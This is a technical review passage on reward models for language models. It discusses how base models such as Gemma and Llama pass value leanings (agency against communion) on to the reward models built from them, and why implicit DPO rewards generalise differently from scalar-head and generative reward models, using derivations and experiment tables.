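Christian and colleagues tried to measure the base model's influence. They computed the correlation between the token rankings of each pair of models and tested four possible predictors of it: whether the two models share a base model, whether they share a developer, how close they are in size, and how close they are on the RewardBench leaderboard. According to the follow-up, the base model alone explains 27% of the variance (R² = .27).

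That figure includes whatever the base model shares with the other three candidate predictors. When Christian and colleagues put all four into one regression, leaderboard position accounted for nearly all of the explained variance, and the base model's contribution (p < .10) missed the usual threshold for significance. A stepwise procedure then kept two predictors, leaderboard position with a coefficient of 0.69 and base model with 0.05, which together explained 80% of the variance. The researchers conclude that the base model matters beyond leaderboard position.

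The sample can't really separate the effect of the base model from that of leaderboard rank. Three of the Gemma-based models hold ranks 2, 3 and 5, and the six Llama-based ones hold ranks 10 to 20. The measure of closeness drops quickly with distance, from 0.5 for neighbours to 0.09 for models ten places apart, so every pair that counts as close also shares a base model. A regression could therefore attribute an effect of the base model to leaderboard rank, or the reverse. The ten models also yield only 45 distinct pairs, and each model appears in nine of them. The .27 figure describes these ten models fairly, but it is a poor estimate of what would happen if a developer swapped one base model for another.

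### Agency and communion

The follow-up replaces "love" and "freedom" with lists of words for agency ("success", "skills", "capability") and communion ("love", "friends", "family"). Psychologists call these categories the Big Two, and Pietraszkiewicz and colleagues published a dictionary of them in 2019. Many of its entries are stems, such as "achiev*", which the researchers completed by hand because an automatic search would have expanded "win*" to "winter". They tested the ten reward models on the nouns among the resulting 963 words.

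For each model and each of the 54 prompts, the study ranked the words by score and took the median rank of each category. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On the negative prompts, both differences reversed.

The reversal rules out some mundane explanations. If Llama-based models scored agency words higher simply because Llama's tokeniser handles them better, or because they are common in its training text, those words would score higher as answers to either question. Instead, the effect depends on the word and the question together, as a difference in values would.

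The effect size is a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so the researchers slightly overstate the effect when they call it "medium". If the values in both groups follow a bell curve, a d of 0.42 means that a random draw from the higher group is higher than a random draw from the lower one about 62% of the time.

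Llama-based models also favor agency only relative to Gemma-based models. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Llama-based models had on average 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and no agency words. The researchers expect these differences to carry over to a policy, which is plausible, but they did not train one to check.

A second dictionary, from Moral Foundations Theory, gave more mixed results. The theory sorts moral intuitions into five kinds, and the researchers used the dictionary's words for the virtues of each kind. The table shows which family of reward models ranked the words higher.

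| Foundation | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Fairness | Llama | no significant difference |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |

Only care follows the same pattern as agency and communion. Gemma-based models rank loyalty words higher than Llama-based models do, even as answers to a question about the worst thing, so it is hard to say that they value loyalty more. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the scores look more like a reaction to certain words, whatever the question, than like a value. More mundane explanations also remain possible for these three. The researchers report these exceptions and base the rest of the study on agency and communion, where the pattern is clear.

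### The same difference in the language models

If the difference comes from the base models, it should exist before reward model training. The researchers took the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which developers usually start from, and measured the log-probability each gives to Big Two nouns as replies. They used the 82 lower-case nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. On the positive prompts, Llama ranked agency nouns higher than Gemma did, and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher than Llama did. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts.

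They then repeated the test on the pretrained versions, which have learned to predict text but have had no instruction tuning. The pattern was nearly as strong (F = 43.2, against 58.3 for the instruction-tuned versions), so instruction tuning can't be its only source. Both tests cover many prompts but only one model from each family, so the F values show that the pattern holds when prompts are reworded, but not that every Gemma differs from every Llama.

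The pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama differ in tokeniser, size and network design as well as in training text, which companies seldom disclose in any detail. "Pretraining" in the study's title covers all of these differences together.

### A score for the difference between two language models

To compare the language models on every token, the researchers turned the difference between them into a reward. With RLHF's usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the best possible result of training a model π₁ on a reward r is a model π₂ with

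π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln [ π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x) ] + β ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect how the responses rank. The remaining terms are the formula for an implicit reward model. The algebra holds even if π₂ wasn't produced by training π₁, so the researchers could use Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂ and interpret the result as the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

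In practice the raw log-ratio fails, because most tokens in a vocabulary are junk that neither model would ever produce as an answer. Their probabilities are minute, but one minute probability can still be a thousand times another, and the logarithm registers only the ratio. The researchers' remedy is the mixture-weighted log-ratio, which multiplies the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. With p for the probability under Gemma and q for the probability under Llama, it is

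MWLR = ½(p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

Here it is for "Freedom" and for a junk token, with invented probabilities.

| Token | p | q | ln q − ln p | ½(p + q) | MWLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.05 | 0.42 | 2.13 | 0.235 | 0.50 |
| junk | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 6.91 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

The junk token's raw log-ratio is more than three times as large as that of "Freedom", but its weighted score is close to zero. The actual score for "Freedom" between these two language models is 0.504, so the invented probabilities are at least possible, although other combinations would give the same score.

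The researchers tested whether the measure could recover a difference they had introduced themselves. They trained a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer the positive prompts with one of ten words, such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty", then compared it with the original on nine held-out prompts. The raw log-ratio did not rank all ten words at the top, but the mixture-weighted version did when the chat template matched the one used in training. The researchers describe the mixture-weighted version as better than every alternative they tried, but in their appendix a version weighted by q alone did just as well. They preferred the mixture because swapping the two models changes only the sign of the result.

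"Freedom" ranks first when the measure is applied to the tokens shared by Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. "Love" ranks second to last at −0.386, above only the Markdown marker for bold type at −0.506. The researchers suggest that agency and communion may be among the largest differences between the two models. The question makes such a result fairly likely, since few answers to it could rank high without naming something people value.

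Several other tokens on Llama's side of the list are word fragments. "Friend" is sixth and "Har" seventh, and they probably begin "Friendship" and "Harmony", both communion words. If one model's tokeniser splits a word and the other's keeps it whole, the first fragment will appear to be preferred by the model whose tokeniser splits it. The list therefore mixes differences in the models' preferred answers with differences in tokenisation.

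The contrast between "Freedom" and "Love" holds across both families. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) and a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion). The gap also grew with model size, almost without exception. Part of this growth may reflect larger models' greater confidence in their preferred answer. Against the same Llama model, the score for "Freedom" rises from 0.50 with the smallest Gemma to 1.29 with the largest. Llama's probability for "Freedom" is the same in both comparisons, so Gemma's must have fallen, from 5% to roughly 0.1% if the invented figure for Llama is right. A large chat model that puts nearly all its probability on "Love" has almost none left for any other answer, which would appear on this measure as a stronger aversion to "Freedom".

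### Training reward models under identical settings

To see how preference training affects the difference between Gemma and Llama, the researchers trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained both on the same preference pairs for two passes, using the Bradley–Terry loss and the same learning rate. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model's weights and learns small additions to them.

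The data came from two collections that don't overlap: the second version of Skywork's preference set, with about 77,000 pairs, and Unified Feedback, with about 850,000. The researchers drew subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. They saved a snapshot every 1,000 training steps and ran an exhaustive token search on each.

In the runs on Skywork's data, the gap between the two models was widest at the first snapshot. As in the published models, the Llama-based model ranked agency words higher and the Gemma-based model ranked communion words higher. The gap narrowed over the first four snapshots and then levelled off without closing. At 16 pairs per step, the models had trained on 64,000 pairs by step 4,000, which was most of the first pass. A second pass over the same pairs did not narrow the gap further.

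The words that moved most were those on which the models differed. Between the first snapshot and the last, the Gemma-based model raised "choice" and lowered "neighbors", "teachers" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised "compromises", "marriages" and "families" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision". The preference data therefore moved the two models towards each other from opposite sides, as one would expect if they had started with different leanings and then learned from the same judgements.

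The snapshots help to explain why "Sonder", an obscure word, ranked near the top for Ray2333's small Gemma-based model in the earlier token search. A different team trained the new Gemma-based model with a different method, yet "Sonder" was its highest-scoring token at step 1,000, after only 16,000 pairs, and was still in the top five at the end. The word's high score therefore more likely came from Gemma than from the preference data.

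The amount of data mattered more than its source. Across the final models, the gap shrank as the number of pairs grew, and the researchers estimate that mitigating it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more, which is more than Skywork's whole collection. Ray2333's models still show a wide gap after more than 630,000 pairs, including for "LOVE" and "freedom", but their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its biases.

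In an exploratory extension, the researchers put Qwen2.5 3B through the same training. The resulting model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. On Skywork's data, the gap between it and the Llama-based model did not narrow and, if anything, widened. The gap also persisted at 106,000 pairs. The figure of 100,000 is therefore a result about one pair of base models, not an amount of data that closes the gap in general. Qwen's top tokens at the end of training were also odd, and included "ERCHANTABILITY", most of a word from software licences.

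### What the runs hold constant

These runs are much better evidence than the comparison of ten published models, because one team controlled the data, the loss and the settings. Swapping the base model still changes several things at once, but size is the easiest to discount as an explanation. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, list 2.61 billion parameters for the Gemma model, 3.21 billion for the Llama model and 3.09 billion for the Qwen model. The Llama and Qwen models stayed furthest apart even though they are almost the same size.

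The tokeniser is harder to rule out. The researchers compared agency and communion words that are single tokens in both vocabularies, so no word was whole for one model and split for the other. But a model that has always seen "harmony" as one token may represent it differently from a model that has always seen it in pieces, and the same could be true of the words around it. Isolating the tokeniser's effect would require pretraining two language models that differ only in their tokenisers, which would cost far more than training a reward model.

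LoRA is another reason for caution, because it restricts how far a network can move from its starting point. It might therefore preserve inherited leanings that a full update of the weights would erase with less data. The published models in the ten-model comparison show the same kind of difference, which suggests that LoRA didn't create it, but the threshold of 100,000 pairs could well be specific to LoRA. The researchers also fixed the random seeds, which makes each run repeatable but doesn't show how much the gap would vary between seeds. With five dataset sizes, an unlucky run could distort the trend.

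The researchers note that they tracked only two dimensions of value, and that erasing differences along many dimensions might take more data. Some differences might also vanish sooner. The plots of the gap during training use only one prompt, the one about the greatest thing ever.

No independent team seems to have repeated the training runs. The closest outside support comes from Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who studied language models rather than reward models. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, they used a psychological model of polite speech to track values during post-training. Values shifted most early on, and the base model and its pretraining data had more persistent effects than the choice of feedback data or training method. This result is broadly similar, though it rests on a different measure. *One Bias After Another* (2026)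 tested whether reward models are influenced by how closely a response resembles the style of particular language models. This resemblance accounts for only about 1% of the variance in reward ranks on average, though for 4–16% with individual models.

### The base model and accuracy

Developers usually choose a base model for accuracy, which also varies a good deal between base models. Ahrabian and colleagues built reward models from 40 chat models with up to 10.3 billion parameters. They trained them on HelpSteer2, a small set of human judgements, using two methods. One method used preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss. The other, regression, trained the model to predict people's ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They tuned the learning rate separately for each base model, which the inheritance study did not do. These are some of their scores on RewardBench, averaged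 over its four categories.

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.9 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.9 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 70.5 | 80.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.1 | 86.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.3 | 88.1 |

At the end of 2024, about half of the top 30 models on RewardBench used a Llama 3 base. Ahrabian and colleagues report that replacing Llama with the best base model of similar size improves performance by 3 to 14 percentage points, with the largest gains in Bradley–Terry reward models.

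The first three rows are the base models from the inheritance runs. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the Llama-based model scores 13 points below the Gemma-based one and not far above the 50 expected from guessing. With regression, the two are level. Llama evidently has the information it needs to judge responses, but something about Bradley–Terry training on this small dataset fails to bring it out. Ahrabian and colleagues saw more overfitting and instability with that loss. This matters for the inheritance runs, which used the same loss and gave every base model the same learning rate. If Llama learned less from each pair, it would also have stayed closer to where it started, and slow learning would explain some of the lasting gap. The inheritance runs had more data, so the problem may have been milder there.

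In the regression results, the Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B models have nearly equal RewardBench averages, 77.7 and 78.0, but their category scores differ. The Llama model scores 87.7 on safety and 59.3 on reasoning, while the Gemma model scores 79.9 and 80.7. A developer who looked only at the averages would miss these differences, and even the category scores would not reveal a leaning towards "love" or "freedom", because RewardBench has no category that tests for it.

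The base model's stage of training also matters. Ahrabian and colleagues trained regression reward models from several versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The purely pretrained version scored 72.9, and a version that the research institute Ai2 had fine-tuned on example conversations scored 84.2. The score fell to 81.6 after Ai2's next stage of training, which used preferences, and to 80.2 after the stage that followed. These versions share a tokeniser, size, network design and pretraining, yet their scores differ by up to 11 points. Running the agency and communion test on them would show how much of the inherited difference later training can change.

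The accuracy ranking of the families isn't stable either. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B beat the one built on Qwen3 8B by between six and seven points on average in two sets of results. Ahrabian and colleagues found the opposite order with Qwen2.5, an older generation of Qwen, and a much smaller dataset.

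## A scalar head compared with rewards read from token probabilities

The way a reward model computes its score is easier to study alone than the choice of base model, because swapping base models changes several things at once. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same base models, on the same preference pairs and with the same Bradley–Terry loss. The explicit models computed the score with a scalar head. The implicit ones used β times the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the original model.

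Any language model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) can serve as an implicit reward model. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the implicit score, so a developer can train a language model on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. The scores can also be used after training. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), for example, selects training pairs by the difference between the implicit scores of their two responses.

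*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, writes the implicit score as a sum over the tokens t₁, t₂, … of the response:

score(x, y) = Σ [ ln π(tᵢ | x, earlier tokens) − ln π_ref(tᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ]

The formula omits β, which scales the rewards without changing their ranking. If training has made each of the three tokens in a stock phrase 1.5 times as probable, the phrase adds 3 × ln 1.5, or about 1.2, to the sum. The phrase may also affect the terms for the tokens that follow it.

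When the original model is unavailable, *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets π_ref to 1, and the score becomes the log-probability of the response. Each token then contributes a negative number or zero, so longer responses tend to score lower regardless of their content.

### A gap in accuracy

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared explicit reward models, which use a scalar head, with implicit ones, whose rewards are read from token probabilities. The base models were Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. Each reward model was trained on one preference dataset, then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out pairs, the two kinds were about even, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90%.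 Across all the settings that differed from training, the implicit models were less accurate by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

The explicit reward model also produced a larger gain when used to train a policy. Lin and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma model with DPO, then for two further rounds in which a reward model scored the policy's new responses. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instruction following, the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

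The two kinds of reward model share nearly all their parameters, and both can fit the training pairs, so the cause of the gap between them isn't obvious. Razin and colleagues looked for it in how each kind learns from a single pair.

### One training step with a scalar head

To keep the algebra simple, suppose training changes only the last layer, which is the scalar head u in the explicit model and the unembedding matrix U in the implicit one.

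Take a training pair whose preferred response has the hidden state h₊ and whose rejected response has h₋. The loss is −ln σ(u · h₊ − u · h₋), and its slope with respect to u is −g (h₊ − h₋). Here g is 1 minus the probability that the model currently gives to the right choice. Gradient descent moves u against the slope, by η g (h₊ − h₋), where η is the learning rate. The score of any other response, with hidden state h_new, therefore changes by

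Δr = η g ⟨h_new, h₊ − h₋⟩

The angle brackets are another notation for the dot product. The tokens of the new response enter the formula only through h_new. The new response's score goes up if its hidden state is more aligned with the preferred response's hidden state than with the rejected response's.

Suppose the prompt is a question, and the training pair prefers "Yes" to "No". In this invented example, the hidden states have two entries instead of thousands: h₊ = (1, 0.2) for "Yes" and h₋ = (−1, 0.1) for "No". Their difference, h₊ − h₋, is (2, 0.1).

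| Response | In training? | Hidden state | Dot product with (2, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | preferred | (1, 0.2) | 2.02 |
| No | rejected | (−1, 0.1) | −1.99 |
| Sure | no | (0.9, 0.3) | 1.83 |
| Never | no | (−0.8, 0.2) | −1.58 |

With a learning rate of 0.1 and two responses that start with equal scores, so that g is 0.5, the step raises the score of "Sure" by about 0.09 and lowers that of "Never" by about 0.08. The model has learned to prefer "Sure" to "Never" without having seen either. This works only because the base model had already placed "Sure" near "Yes". If the base model had placed it near "No", the same step would have lowered its score.

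### The same step with token probabilities

For a one-token response, a language model computes the probability from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, h_x, before it has read any of the response:

ln π(y|x) = U_y · h_x − ln Z

U_y is the row of the unembedding matrix for the token y, and Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This calculation uses none of the four hidden states in the example. In the implicit model, "Sure" and "Never" differ only in their rows of the matrix.

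A step on the pair adds η g β h_x to the row for "Yes" and subtracts it from the row for "No". The rows for "Sure" and "Never" don't change. Their probabilities still change, because "Yes" and "No" now take up a different share of the total, but both change by the same factor. In the next table, again with invented numbers, training has doubled the weight of "Yes" and halved the weight of "No" before the probabilities are rescaled.

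| Token | Probability before | Probability after | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.400 | 0.667 | 0.51 |
| No | 0.400 | 0.167 | −0.88 |
| Sure | 0.100 | 0.083 | −0.18 |
| Never | 0.050 | 0.042 | −0.18 |
| all others | 0.050 | 0.042 | −0.18 |

Multiplying the last column by β gives the implicit score. "Sure" and "Never" have exactly the same score, and further training on "Yes" and "No" can't change that. The score for "Sure" has also fallen, even though it means the same as the preferred answer.

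### Longer responses

With more than one token, an implicit model does use hidden states from within the response. Razin and colleagues derive the effect of a training step by comparing every token of the new response with every token of the two training responses. Each comparison contributes the dot product of the hidden states just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient ρ. The contributions count positively for the preferred response and negatively for the rejected one, and the total is multiplied by η g β². The coefficient is

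ρ = m − p₁ − p₂ + s

Here m is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The term p₁ is the probability of the new token at the training token's position, and p₂ is the probability of the training token at the new token's position. The last term, s, measures the overlap of the two next-token distributions. It is the sum, over all tokens in the vocabulary, of the product of each token's two probabilities.

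Suppose that at both places the language model gives "yes" and "sure" a probability of 0.5 each. The overlap s is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If both responses have "yes" there, ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. If the preferred training response has "yes" and the new response has "sure", ρ is 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5. Since the hidden states before the two tokens are presumably similar, the step raises the score of a response with "yes" and lowers the score of a response with "sure".

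This happens because raising the probability of one word takes probability away from the alternatives. When two tokens differ, ρ is most likely to be negative if each would have fitted well in the other's place, as synonyms usually do. An implicit model can therefore lower the score of a response that means the same as a preferred one, or raise the score of one that means the same as a rejected one.

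### What the theorem proves

Theorem 2 in the same paper generalizes the one-token example. It assumes that the hidden states are fixed, all training responses are one token long, both kinds of model can rank every training pair correctly, and the learning rate is small enough for gradient descent to converge. The test pairs are made up of one-token responses that did not occur in training.

Under these assumptions, both models eventually rank all the training pairs correctly. On the test pairs, the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 0.5 throughout training, because every pair is a tie and a tie counts as half correct. This is true no matter how good the base model's hidden states are.

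Let u* be the shortest vector that scores each preferred training response at least 1 higher than its rejected partner. After enough training, the explicit model is guaranteed to rank correctly every test pair that u* ranks correctly. In the example with one training pair, u* points along (2, 0.1), so the model gets "Sure" and "Never" right. If the hidden states are badly organised, u* might rank few test pairs correctly, and the guarantee would be of little use.

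Both main assumptions put the implicit model at a disadvantage. With one-token responses, it never uses a hidden state that reflects the response. The theorem also assumes that the hidden states are frozen. If they could change, a training step could move h_x towards the row for "Yes" and away from the row for "No". Words with similar meanings tend to have similar rows, so this would probably raise "Sure" relative to "Never". Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is simplified, and they train all the parameters in their experiments. They also mention a proof by Im and Li, under similar conditions, that an implicit model can generalise to new prompts if the responses appeared in training.

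### Agreement in other words

The first experiment, which stays close to the theory, used prompts from Persona, a dataset of questions about whether a language model agrees with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four replies that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: never". They trained the models on 80 prompts, always with an agreeing reply as the preferred one, and tested them on 40 more. They then tested the models on new replies with the same meanings, such as "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope". The base models were Pythia 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, with three random seeds each.

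| Replies | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| as in training | training | 1 | 1 |
| as in training | new | 1 | 1 |
| reworded | training | 1 | 0.022 |
| reworded | new | 1 | 0.019 |

The implicit models generalized to new prompts but not to new replies. Their accuracy of 0.02 is far worse than guessing, as they ranked disagreement above agreement in 98% of pairs. Theorem 2 predicts ties, so it can't explain a reversal. The analysis of longer responses can explain it, because a mismatch between tokens in those responses may push a score in the wrong direction.

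The choice of replies probably contributed too. Two of the four rejected replies in training begin with "My", and so do both of the reworded agreeing replies. Training made "My" less probable as an opening word, which would have lowered the implicit scores of the replies that should have won. The theory describes this kind of superficial cue, so the result supports the general claim. But the 0.02 may depend on this coincidence, and other rewordings might have given a figure closer to 0.5.

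A simpler explanation for the explicit models' perfect score is that the base models' hidden states already distinguished agreeing from disagreeing, so a scalar head could use that distinction. Before training any reward model, Razin and colleagues computed u* from those hidden states. It ranked all the reworded pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the others.

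### General chat and mathematics

The larger experiment used six instruction-tuned base models: Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and Llama 3.1 8B. One set of reward models was trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat preferences, and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which contains right and wrong solutions to math problems. Both the scalar-head and token-probability models reached over 99% accuracy on their training pairs, so neither kind had simply learned less.

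The researchers used GPT-4.1 to make three more versions of the UltraFeedback test, one with all the responses paraphrased, one with them translated into French, and one with them translated into Spanish. They checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and found that 39 kept the meaning. They also tested on the mathematics and code sections of RewardBench. Each test set had 200 pairs, and the accuracies are averages over the six base models and three random seeds.

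| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | the same, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 |
| UltraFeedback | the same, in French | 0.645 | 0.616 |
| UltraFeedback | the same, in Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 0.513 | 0.737 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 0.754 | 0.830 |
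| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | 0.487 | 0.475 |
| RewardMATH | the same, paraphrased | 0.467 | 0.433 |
| RewardMATH | the same, in French | 0.484 | 0.475 |
| RewardMATH | the same, in Spanish | 0.485 | 0.462 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 0.604 | 0.740 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models are less robust than explicit ones to changes in wording but do as well or better when the subject changes. On the paraphrased chat responses, the explicit model did better in all 18 comparisons between models with the same base model and seed.

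The explicit models are more accurate than the implicit models on reworded chat responses, but their accuracy doesn't fall less when the wording changes. Paraphrasing lowers accuracy by 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit models, while translation into French lowers it by 10.7 and 3.0 points. The explicit models already lead by about 11 points on the original test responses, and paraphrasing barely changes that lead. Razin and colleagues reply, in effect, that the original test already changes the wording, because its responses resemble the training responses in content but not in their exact words. This is reasonable, but it makes their account harder to test, since nearly any new response to a familiar kind of prompt would count as a change of wording.

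Lin and colleagues had found no such gap on held-out pairs, and UltraFeedback was one of their datasets. (Yong Lin co-wrote both papers.) The size of the training set may explain the difference, because a sample of 2,000 pairs covers relatively little wording, and that would most affect a model that depends on particular tokens. The training settings also differed, as Lin and colleagues gave each kind of reward model its own learning rate and number of passes, while Razin and colleagues used the same settings for both.

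Outside the Persona experiment, the clearest evidence for the theory comes from models trained on RewardMATH and tested on RewardBench mathematics. Explicit and implicit models both reach 97% on RewardMATH itself, but on RewardBench the explicit models reach 99% and the implicit models score at chance. The collections may differ in more than wording, though. An accuracy of 97% after a thousand pairs is also surprisingly high for models this small if they are checking the mathematics. Some easier cue, such as the layout of the solutions, may separate right from wrong in both collections, in a form that transferred with the scalar head but not with the token probabilities.

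Implicit models did better on code after either kind of training, and on RewardBench mathematics after training on chat. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The two responses in a code pair score only 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations apart after training on chat, compared with 0.7 to 1.1 in the other tests, possibly because they are nearly identical text with a mistake in one of them. A score with a separate term for each token might register such a mistake better than a score computed from a single vector that summarises the whole response.

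Two other differences between explicit and implicit reward models could have caused the gap. An implicit score depends on hidden states from the middle of the response, which may be misleading, and it subtracts the log-probability under the original model. To test both possibilities with Llama 3.1 8B, Razin and colleagues trained an explicit model on the average of all the response's hidden states and an implicit model without the subtraction. The pattern of results stayed the same, as it did when they changed β and the learning rate.

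Paraphrase and translation replace most of a response's words at once, so these experiments measure sensitivity to wording in general. None of them adds a trigger to an otherwise unchanged response. It is fair to infer from the theory that an implicit model would react more strongly to one particular phrase, but the experiments don't test this.

### Whether generating is harder than verifying

A rival explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them, because it is also a language model and raising a response's score means making the model more likely to write it. For many tasks, recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, so a model that has to learn both might be a worse judge than a model that only has to learn to recognise good answers.

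Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) develop a version of this argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They mainly ask why training a policy with a separate reward model usually works better than applying DPO directly to the same data. They prove that the two methods produce the same policy if both kinds of reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions and training is perfect. Because the results differ in practice, they look for the cause in what is easier to learn from limited data.

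Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts. Accuracy on held-out pairs was highest with a scalar head. It was lower when the score was the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, and lower still when they also subtracted the reference model's log-probabilities, as DPO does. They suggest that the rule for judging a summary is simpler than the procedure for writing one, so a scalar head can learn it from fewer examples. In support, they report that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

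Razin and colleagues object that an implicit model can recognise good answers without being able to write them, because its score depends on how much a response's probability has changed, not on how high it is. Their Theorem 1 shows that an implicit model can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while its total probability of producing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With β at 0.01 and δ at 0.05, the factor is e⁵, or about 148. If the original model had one chance in a billion of answering correctly, the trained model could score every correct answer above every incorrect one and still have less than one chance in six million of producing a correct answer itself.

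Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is simple, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. Each prompt described a network of ten points. The preferred response was a valid route, and the rejected response was an ordering of the points that did not form one. The reward models, built on Pythia 1B, were trained on 1,000 such pairs. On 200 new pairs, the explicit model scored 0.980 and the implicit model 0.993. The implicit model was also asked to generate a route once for each training and test prompt, and it never produced a valid one.

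This refutes the simple form of the rival explanation, in which a model must be able to generate before it can verify. It is weaker evidence against the argument about limited data, because Swamy and colleagues claim that a scalar head needs fewer examples on tasks like summarising, and one artificial task can't settle that. The cycle task may also suit implicit models unusually well, because a route fails as soon as one step uses a missing connection, and a score with a term for each token can penalise that step. The merits of a summary are spread over the whole text. Both explanations could be partly right, and Razin and colleagues allow that the difficulty of generating may affect the quality of the policies that DPO produces.

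*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes another way for implicit rewards to go wrong. Its smallest example has three possible responses, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a language model with a single adjustable parameter. The model's implicit rewards can only be approximately multiples of (1, −1, 0). If most of the comparisons are between the first response and the third, training correctly puts the first above the third, which gives rewards of about (α, −α, 0) for some positive α. This ranks the second response last, although it is the best. A scalar head with the same restriction would make the same mistake, so the error comes from the model being too limited to express the true rewards, not from reading rewards from token probabilities.

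### Asking for "Yes" or "No"

In experiments by Razin and colleagues, generative reward models behave like explicit reward models, even though they take their scores from token probabilities, as implicit ones do.

The design comes from *Generative Verifiers* (2024). The prompt and response go into a language model, followed by a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability of "Yes" as the next token. Training raises the probability of "Yes" after preferred responses and of "No" after rejected ones:

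L = −ln P(Yes | x, y⁺) − ln P(No | x, y⁻)

Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this one gives each response a label of its own.

The model computes the probability of "Yes" from the hidden state h at the end of the whole text, including the response. The log-odds of "Yes" against "No" are (U_Yes − U_No) · h, which has the same form as a scalar head with u = U_Yes − U_No. The score uses the probabilities of the same two tokens for every response, so the words of the response can affect it only through the hidden state. The algebra for a training step is slightly more complicated than for a scalar head. Similarity to a preferred response never lowers the score, but similarity to a rejected response can sometimes raise it.

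In the Persona experiment, the generative models ranked all the reworded replies correctly. After training on UltraFeedback, their accuracy was 0.714 on the original test and 0.667 on the paraphrased version, a smaller drop than for the explicit or implicit models. After training on RewardMATH, they scored 0.918 on RewardBench mathematics, while the implicit models scored 0.515. But like the explicit models, they did poorly when tested on a different subject from the one they were trained on. After training on chat, they scored 0.497 on RewardBench mathematics, while the implicit models scored 0.737.

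The robust and fragile models therefore differ in how they compute the score, not in whether the score is a token probability. The implicit models add up the probabilities of the response's own tokens, while the other two kinds read the response and then compute a single output.

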